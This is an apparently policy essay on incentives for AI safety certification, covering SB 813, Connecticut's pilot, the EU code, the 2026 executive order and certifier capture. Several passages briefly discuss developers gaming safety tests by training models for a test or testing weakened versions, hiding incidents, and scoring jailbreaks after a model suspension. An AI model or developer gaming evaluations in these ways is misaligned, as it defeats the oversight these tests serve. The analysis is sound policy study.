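California's legislature has debated this publicly. SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered even broader protection than Ball's proposal. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and certification would be a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become a certifier itself and where Ball was a fellow.

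The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that the reward would destroy an existing incentive. The threat of being sued gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers. Once certified, it would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Companies that only used a certified model would be better off not investigating its dangers, since ignorance would help them show that they had not caused harm intentionally. The committee imagined a firm that notices serious faults in a certified driving system and puts it on the road anyway. If the car killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could sue neither the firm nor the developer.

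Shielding certified developers from liability can weaken their incentive to add safeguards that the standard does not require. Suppose one such safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion judgment from 5% to 3%. Under ordinary liability, it saves the developer $40 million on average, so it is worth buying. Under complete immunity, it saves nothing. A partial shield that defeated three-quarters of such claims would reduce the saving to $10 million, and the developer still would not buy the safeguard. If the shield defeated only a quarter of them, the saving would be $30 million and the safeguard would be worth buying. A weak shield can therefore preserve most of the incentive, but it is also a smaller reward for getting certified.

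Supporters of SB 813, including a group of academics, replied that the technology changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards and keep them current. Ball also argues that liability is a poor incentive to begin with. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, awards for similar harms vary widely, and victims receive only about half of what defendants pay. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault.

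These are real faults in tort law, but the reply succeeds only if certification is strict. If the certifier demands every safeguard worth its cost, removing the threat of lawsuits takes away no useful incentive for the developer, but if the certifier is lax, the public has traded one check for a worse one. The committee feared lax certification because certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards.

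Ball suggests a compromise in which the safe harbour would cover only harms below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would get weaker protection or none. This may remove liability for the harms it deters best. A large developer can pay a $300 million judgment and will spend money to avoid one. It could not pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted it, so the threat of being sued for one deters less than the size of the harm would suggest. The compromise would therefore have to rely mostly on the certifier's standard to prevent harms both above and below the limit.

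### What California and Connecticut enacted

After the committee's criticism in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. That was a much smaller reward, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of care. The presumption would mainly have helped developers when there was little evidence against them.

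The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions also dropped the presumption. By summer 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. It offered certified developers no protection in court. The governor signed a shorter bill without the commission on 9 September 2026.

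| Text | What the developer gets in court | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A complete defence to injury and property claims | Sue for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption of due care | Sue, and rebut the presumption with evidence |
| SB 813, June 2026 | No stated benefit | Sue as before |
| SB 813, enacted September 2026 | An audit counts as relevant evidence | Sue as before, and dispute what the audit proves |
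| Connecticut pilot, April 2026 bill | Verification is admissible in some private suits | Sue as before |

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The court may consider the audit but need not presume anything from it. By the law's express terms, nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California, and it does not amount to a state endorsement of any system.

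This is a very small reward. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill on behalf of lawyers for injured people, said in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices. The new law mostly confirms what they described. It also mentions having an audit performed, but not passing one. A court can presumably read the results, so an audit that found serious faults might help the person suing. The rule therefore offers more to a developer confident in its safeguards than to one with something to hide, as it should.

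The reward will not arrive soon either. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. But the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to approve IVOs, the private certifiers. The law reduces the cost of taking part, though, because the agency must, where practicable, accept audits that developers have already commissioned to meet similar requirements. For now, California's scheme will probably appeal to developers that want an audit for other reasons, such as reassuring customers.

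Connecticut offers developers slightly more and targets the benefit better. Its governor signed a broad AI law on 14 May 2026, and its pilot for independent verification begins on 1 July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) set out the terms in an April analysis of the bill. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). If a private person sues over an injury or property damage, the developer may use its verification as evidence, but only about the specific risk that the IVO checked. A developer whose model was verified for data security could not use that finding in a case about bad medical advice.

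The developer loses even this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. These exclusions are worth copying because they tie the reward to the risk the IVO actually checked and keep a private certificate from weakening public enforcement.

It is unclear how much developers would value stronger protection from liability. It should be worth most to a company with a lot of money to lose and many users it can't vet. Yet the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represent industry, opposed SB 813 even when it offered near-total immunity. They complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. Either the companies did not expect many successful lawsuits, or they thought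 they couldn't predict what certification would require. A legislature should find out which before it restricts injured people's right to sue.

According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs rather than offer them a reward of this kind. Those developers would still typically choose and pay their own certifier.

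### Lighter supervision and smaller fines

A regulator that already supervises developers can offer to supervise the careful ones less. The European Union does this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The voluntary code explains how a developer can meet its mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

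A signatory gets three benefits. It can use the code to show that it complies with the law, while other developers must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. It can expect fewer questions, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may send other developers more requests for information. And if it breaks the law, the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting the fine.

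The smaller fine is probably the least valuable of these benefits. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the company sees a 10% chance of the maximum fine and expects its signature to reduce the amount by a fifth. The discount is worth €12 million, a small sum for a company of that size. Knowing in advance what the regulator will accept may be worth far more, since it reduces the risk of having to redesign a safety process after launch.

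Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Companies can therefore find the same code reassuring or worrying, depending on how far their existing practice is from its terms.

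Easier treatment for companies that sign the code costs the public little money and saves the regulator some time. The risk is that the regulator stops looking at companies just because they have signed. Evidence is needed to establish whether signatories behave differently. The Commission can limit the risk by checking whether signatories follow the code and withdrawing the easier treatment from those that don't.

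The AI Act offers a second form of lighter treatment through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system under a national authority's supervision for a limited time. If the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaches of the Act. The company remains liable for damage to other people. At the end, it receives a report that it can use to speed up the formal assessment of its product.

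Sandboxes suit small companies building products such as medical or recruitment tools. The Act requires a formal assessment of such tools and gives smaller firms priority access to the sandboxes. Frontier developers benefit less because the EU does not require approval before the release of a general-purpose model, so a good sandbox report cannot speed up approval. Sandboxes also suspend fines during supervised testing but leave developers liable to victims. A regulator could offer the same terms to a frontier developer that let officials test a model before release and reported what went wrong.

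### Contracts, tax credits and prestige

Legislators who oppose regulation may still agree to spend money. This is the main argument in *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) for using rewards in the United States, where Arbel sees little support for mandates. He proposes several rewards.

Government agencies could favour developers with good safety records when they buy AI. Arbel proposes combining this preference with faster security clearances and access to government datasets for safety research. The preference can start quickly and matters to developers that want public customers, but its effect depends on the size of the contracts. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is a large sum for most suppliers but a small share of a leading lab's costs. If the safest supplier is not the cheapest or the best,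 the public pays more or gets a worse product. A powerful buyer can also demand things that have nothing to do with safety, or that make a model less safe, so the preference should depend on a published standard.

Tax credits could reward a developer for spending on safety research. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit changed where they spent it, and regulators later approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel thinks AI safety has the same allocation problem. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by his account gave it 1% or 2%.

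Developers might relabel ordinary research as safety research to claim the credit. This is easy because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful, and Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. He argues, however, that auditors can check claims, and that companies already spend so much on capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense.

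A developer can easily claim a credit for safety work that it would have done anyway. If it already spends $500 million on qualifying research, a 20% credit costs the public $100 million for no additional safety work. Paying only for spending above an earlier baseline would help, but the credit would still reward the amount spent, whereas a certificate can reward what the money achieved.

Arbel's other tax proposal avoids some of this by paying the customer. A business that bought a certified AI service would get a tax credit of perhaps 10%, which would make certified models cheaper than their rivals. In the earlier calculation, the credit raises V for the certified developer and lowers U for the uncertified one. In Tsoy's model, customers as a group would pay for more safety but bargain separately, and the credit also addresses that gap. The cost to the public would grow with AI sales and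 could become very large.

Prestige is the least expensive incentive to offer. Arbel suggests a public ranking on safety and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. A certificate can also confer prestige. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an explainer given to legislators in Minnesota, treats a "gold standard" seal as the basic reward and legal protection as an optional extra. Labs compete for talented researchers, some of whom care about safety, so recognition could help them recruit.

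Arbel's evidence that prestige works as an incentive is weak. He cites an estimate that the Baldrige award for quality management brought benefits about 820 times its costs, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned that estimate. He also notes that worksites in a voluntary programme of the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But OSHA generally admits only worksites whose injury rates are already below average, so the figure can't show that joining made them safer. Arbel is also too confident that companies can't fake prestige, since a lab can train a model to do well on whatever a public ranking measures. Awards are best used alongside a stronger reward.

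### The developers that these rewards miss

Nearly all of these rewards depend on the developer selling a model to customers within the promisor's reach. Some of the riskiest developers may not sell to such customers.

A company that keeps its best model for its own research does not need permission to sell it or a certificate to show buyers. China's filing rule does not apply, because it covers only services offered to the public. Protection from misuse claims has no value to the company either, because the model has no outside users. The model might still escape, or someone might steal its weights.

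The promisor can reach such a company in two ways. If the company also sells other models, the promisor can make the reward for those depend on how the company handles the one it keeps in-house. Ball supports regulating the whole firm, including its internal models, partly for this reason. If the company sells nothing, the promisor can offer an input it needs. Ball mentions a proposal to give large data centres easier federal permits in return for strict cybersecurity. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power whether or not the developer ever sells it, so a permit can be valuable even to a company that doesn't need market access. The condition would have to last as long as the data centre operates, because the company keeps the building after it has the permit.

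When a developer releases its weights openly, a promisor can refuse permission before release but can't effectively withdraw it afterwards, because people will already have copied the model. The developer often can't monitor how others use the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Ball expects courts to treat these developers harshly, because a company that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions. Open developers would therefore value a safe harbour most, but would also find its conditions hardest to meet. Ball suggests that open models have their own certifier and standards. Those standards would have to focus on what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, and the developer could not release a model that failed. A 10% tax credit for customers would also do little for these developers, because their models are free to download.

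Foreign developers respond only if they want something from the country the offer comes from. Arbel points to energy-efficiency credits, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers to redesign products for American buyers. A foreign AI company with many paying American customers might do the same. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to Chinese models, but he has not explained how an American body would compel developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit them. TechCentral adds that countries such as South Africa, which use frontier AI without building it, would have no say in the body that decided which models reached their markets, so their governments might prefer a supplier outside the scheme.

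The hardest case is a foreign developer that gives its weights away. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released the company's latest model openly. A US promisor could still offer rewards to the American cloud companies that host such models if they host only tested ones. That would reach customers who rent the model from those companies, but not anyone who runs it on their own machines.

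## Writing conditions that a developer can meet

A developer decides how much to spend on safety before anyone inspects the result. If it has no idea what the certifier will look for, it expects about the same chance of the reward whether it complies or cheats. The reward then gives it almost no reason to comply, even if the certifier privately applies an excellent standard.

A little uncertainty can have the opposite effect. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that people facing a vague legal rule may do more than it requires, to be safe, or may do less. Suppose, with invented figures, that access is worth $1,000 million and that a developer thinks the required safeguards are equally likely to cost $350 million, $400 million or $450 million. Its best choice is to spend $450 million, which guarantees approval. Now suppose the three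 possibilities are $50 million, $400 million and $750 million. The average is the same, but the developer's best choice is to spend only $50 million. This gives it a one in three chance of approval and an expected gain of about $283 million, compared with $250 million if it spends $750 million to guarantee approval. A promisor can leave the last details of a standard uncertain, but developers need to know roughly how much it requires.

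### Four kinds of condition

A promisor can require a process, such as hiring an auditor, or a minimum score on a test. It can also make the reward depend on an outcome, such as a year without serious misuse. The fourth option is to require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes the safety case and an assessor looks for flaws in it.

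| Condition | What the developer knows beforehand | How it could game the condition | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | What it has to do | Go through the motions | Little to see that a step happened, much more to judge its quality |
| Test score | The pass mark, if the promisor publishes it | Train the model for the test, or test a weakened version | A lot to build a good test, less to run it |
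| Outcome | What must not happen | Hide incidents or blame someone else | Little for visible harms, but a long wait |
| Safety case | The claim it must prove, but not what will convince the assessor | Leave out awkward evidence | Many hours of expert time for each case |

The White House accord of September 2026 consists mostly of process conditions. For example, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they will put their internal controls in place, according to CNA. Anyone can check whether a company has made this announcement. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish labs that break these public promises. Precise promises would be easier to enforce than vague ones. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, so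 a process condition works best where the step itself reduces the danger, such as keeping a model's weights on isolated machines.

A test score gives more information about the model itself, but good tests take a lot of work to build and soon stop being useful. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it, one of them in just over five hours. Once every new model solves a test, the test can no longer show which models are the most dangerous.

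Scoring is also difficult when the model is an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), said that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way. Examining every step takes more time, and the US government's testing centre has only $10 million a year for all its work.

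Rewarding developers for avoiding rare disasters gives them very little incentive to be careful, even though outcomes seem the fairest basis for a reward, since safety is what the public wants. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and a careless developer's has a 5% chance. If the reward depends on a year without a disaster, the careful developer has a 99% chance of getting it and the careless one has a 95% chance. Being careful therefore raises the expected value of a $1 billion reward by only $40 million. The promisor also learns of a failure only after the harm. Outcome conditions suit smaller, more frequent harms, such as fraud, because a year's figures are better evidence of how careful the developer was.

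Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. They suit a new technology because the developer can use new methods without waiting for a regulator to rewrite its rules. But they can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer with a good record could easily make the same assumption.

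For frontier models, the best condition is probably a safety case that must include results from specified tests, plus a few fixed security processes. The promisor should publish examples of cases it accepted and rejected, with sensitive details removed, so that developers don't have to guess how much evidence is enough.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it. Officials share these assessments with developers "as appropriate".

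The order also called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order sets no timetable for releasing the model to everyone else. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days of government access and that some industry officials wanted 14.

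Under one clause, the order can't be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or any requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Under another, the order gives nobody a legally enforceable right or benefit, so a developer that hands over its model can't go to court to demand anything in return.

The order is incomplete as a condition for a reward. Its benchmark measures what a model can do, which determines whether the government will want to review it, but doesn't measure whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for release. In the terms of an if-then commitment, the order has a secret tripwire but no required safeguard. If the government published the threshold, developers would know which models it wants to review, but they still wouldn't know what earns approval.

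In *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, Austin and Barsky (2026) point out that agencies have wide discretion over the capabilities, benchmarks and thresholds that trigger a review. They also expect customers, policymakers and business partners to press developers to take part. A developer may therefore feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme it cannot prepare for.

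### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the information to everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

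Some of the framework's contents leaked after officials went through it with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments and employees would have limited access to them. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some use of the model for up to a month, which would add to the burden of taking part.

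Secrecy also gives some developers an advantage. A developer that has read the framework can prepare for a review, while a smaller rival has to guess and may waste money on the wrong safeguards. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Nolan reports that some makers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Being left out could also help open-model developers, since they would face fewer obstacles to release.

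The White House had still not released the framework by 6 October 2026, when Semafor's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much industry had influenced it. Three weeks earlier, the government had given 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for information about the policy. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records only "very partly" revealed the framework.

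Dean Ball, who proposed the safe harbour scheme, had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and agreed that the government had to do something about catastrophic risk. But in June he argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had created a licensing system in practice. By then the government had suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Until a standard existed, he expected the answer to be "no" whenever a lab asked to release a model to the public.

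That prediction was too strong. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the problem that prompted them. But Anthropic learned what would satisfy officials by negotiating with them after it had lost access. No developer could have read the requirement beforehand and built a model to meet it, so the episode supports Ball's criticism. Ball may have an interest in the matter, since his essay carries a note that it does not give OpenAI's views, and OpenAI's model was one of those affected.

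Ball also doubts that officials could write a good standard without seeing how safeguards perform in public use. A government that waits for perfect safeguards before allowing release won't get the evidence it needs to judge them. Officials could instead let a developer start with a limited number of users, and state in advance which results would allow a wider release.

### How much needs to be secret

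There are good reasons to keep some of a test secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that detailed benchmarks for cyberattacks could help malicious people evaluate or improve their own systems. A published test is also easier to train for, and it might reveal which weaknesses an intelligence agency knows about. A public threshold could help a developer avoid review by keeping a model's score just below it.

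This justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the definitions, the timetable or the safeguards that a developer needs. Driving examiners publish what they will mark without publishing the route. The government could similarly publish the kinds of attack it tests for and the level of protection it expects, and give every qualifying developer a practice version of the test under a confidentiality agreement. Developers would still be unsure of the exact pass mark, but if the range of possible marks was narrow, most would add a safety margin.

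Critics with very different views of regulation have objected to the secrecy. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, as saying that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which distrusts such rules, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as calling the decision not to publish "baffling".

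Congress could at least limit how long a review takes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA for a 30-day review, which the NSA could extend by another 30 days. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Otherwise, the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to deploy it. The developer would know the longest possible delay in advance, but would learn the recommendations only after building the model. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations, and these could solve the problem if they stated beforehand what the NSA may ask for.

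### A shared scale for safeguard failures

A condition also has to cover failures after approval. No developer can promise that its model will never be jailbroken, so no developer could meet a condition that punished every jailbreak. The parties need a way to tell a minor failure from one that justifies withdrawing access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that without an agreed measure, developers are unsure what to fix first and governments are unsure when to act.

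Anthropic was drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal, as of 30 June 2026, would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what the user could already do with existing tools;
- how wide a range of harmful tasks it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

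The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the failure could cause harm. A narrow, laborious technique that offers nothing new would score low on all four.

The scale gives a government and a developer a common vocabulary, but it is not yet a condition. The published proposal has no cut-off scores and no method for combining the four criteria. Simply averaging them would be a mistake, because a well-funded attacker might put great effort into a jailbreak that others would find too difficult. Anthropic commits to immediate action only for the most severe failures, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. To turn the scale into a condition, a government could promise not to suspend a model over a failure below a stated score if the developer fixed it within, say, two weeks.

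Who does the scoring also matters, because the scale leaves room for judgement and Anthropic, which proposed it, has an interest in low scores. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak behind its suspension had exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. On its proposed scale, such a finding would score low for added capability. Anthropic may well be right, but a government would want someone other than the developer to test the claim.

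Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also lowers its score as other models improve, because the same failure adds less to what an attacker can already do. That makes sense for judging one developer's contribution to the danger, but it loosens the standard whenever competitors release riskier models. A promisor could prevent this by using a fixed list of existing tools and updating it only at a formal review.

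### Raising the standard without punishing success

Standards for frontier AI have to tighten as models become more capable. Ball thought a standard published in June could be irrelevant by September. But if every good result leads to a tougher requirement, developers have a reason to avoid good results. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modelled the ratchet effect in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). A planner sets the terms of a firm's bonus without knowing how efficient the firm is. The planner learns about the firm's efficiency from its output and toughens the terms in the next period, because it can't commit to ignoring what it has learned. An efficient firm foresees this and may produce less than it could, so that the planner mistakes it for an inefficient one. To get the firm to reveal its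 efficiency, the planner has to pay more at the start.

An AI developer could face the same choice. Anthropic reported that its new safeguard for Fable 5 blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. If the government made 99% the minimum for every later repair, the next developer in that position would have a reason to offer 95% and claim it could do no better.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $30 million this year by exceeding the standard, for instance by winning a premium for the safest model. If the regulator then raises the standard to match, which costs the developer $20 million at each of its next three releases, the developer loses $30 million overall. A developer that expects this will hold back. If the regulator promises to leave the standard alone for the next two releases, the later cost falls to $20 million and the developer gains $10 million by exceeding the standard.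 This invented example shows why a promisor that offers a premium should not immediately turn the winning result into the new minimum.

The ratchet effect is not inevitable. A leading developer may welcome a tougher standard if its rivals would find it harder to meet. The effect should also be weaker when one standard applies to the whole industry than when each developer gets its own. But there are few frontier developers, so a single good result can still raise a common standard. A regulator can weaken the effect further by tightening the rules in response to new dangers, such as a new method of attack, rather than simply because a developer has shown it can do more.

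**Notice periods.** The regulator can promise, for example, six months between announcing a requirement and applying it. Developers can then build the new safeguard into training, which may be cheaper than adding it just before release. But the known weakness remains in the meantime, and some developers will rush to release models before the requirement applies. Six months is also a long time in frontier AI. The promise therefore needs an exception for emergencies. A severity scale could define emergencies narrowly enough that developers don't expect the regulator to use the exception for routine changes.

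**Scheduled reviews.** A regulator can instead change the standard only at scheduled reviews, perhaps twice a year. Developers know when it may change, and the regulator can consider evidence from all of them together. But a developer might delay publishing a good result until just after a review. Regulators also miss deadlines. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and the agency has often been late. For AI, a late review could leave a standard in force after it no longer measures anything useful.

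**Protection for approved models.** A regulator can also let a model that met the old standard stay on sale after the standard changes. This protects the developer's existing investment, but if the protection lasts too long, it rewards developers for keeping old products. The US Clean Air Act set stricter requirements for new power plants than for existing ones, which encouraged utilities to keep old, dirty plants running. An AI developer might similarly keep updating an old model to avoid submitting a new one for review. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill addresses this by requiring another review after a "substantial" modification, though the regulations would have to define "substantial" carefully.

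Protection can be much shorter for AI models than for power plants. Ball notes that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A year's protection would therefore preserve much of the reward's value, provided the regulator could end it early for a severe safeguard failure. A regulator can't recall open-weight models, so it would have to consider the dangers it expected from them over several years.

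## Choosing who certifies and how they are paid

Clear conditions are of little use if the certifier passes developers that do not meet them. This can happen without bribery. If a developer chooses and pays its certifier, a certifier that refuses a client may lose the next fee to a more lenient competitor. Certifiers that want to stay in business therefore learn to pass more applicants, including more that do not meet the conditions.

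Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a certifier passes 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. A buyer who sees its certificate can be about 82% sure that the developer is careful. If competition leads the certifier to pass 70% of careless developers, that figure drops to 56%, only slightly above the 50% the buyer would assume without a certificate. Buyers who realise this stop paying extra for certified models. Careful developers then have the most reason to leave the scheme, because they are the ones paying for real safeguards, and their leaving makes the certificate even less reliable.

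*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI buyers already discount all safety claims equally because they can't tell which are true. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. Investors who have trouble assessing risk need a certificate, but they would also struggle to notice if it had become worthless.

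### What the TRUSTe seal was worth

TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. He used data on about half a million popular websites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

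Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

A certifier that earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal is unlikely to set tough rules, as Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The certifier TRUSTe, for example, relied mostly on applicants' reports about themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints about its members since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

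The seal still survived for years. Edelman attributes this to some users judging a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies, and none of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were untrustworthy. The trend is approximate because he judged past members by their behaviour at the time of his study. A new AI certificate could follow the same path if leading developers join first and the certifier then lowers its standards to grow.

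A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. It may have been the better certifier, but with so few failures, the difference from other sites could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with its seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than the others. BBBOnLine also lost the competition for clients. It attracted few members, had a backlog of applications and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

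TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and that some of the offending sites Edelman named had left its programme. The first objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But ordinary users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and TRUSTe acknowledged that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". An AI certificate should state on its face which dangers the certifier checked, or buyers will assume that it covers all of them.

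### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites was observational. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that changed the auditors' incentives.

From 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

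The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants under the old system reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
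- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many only just. The changes cut these false passes by 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new terms applied. The improvement therefore came from the new terms, not from hiring more honest auditors.

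About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest certification might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored the results.

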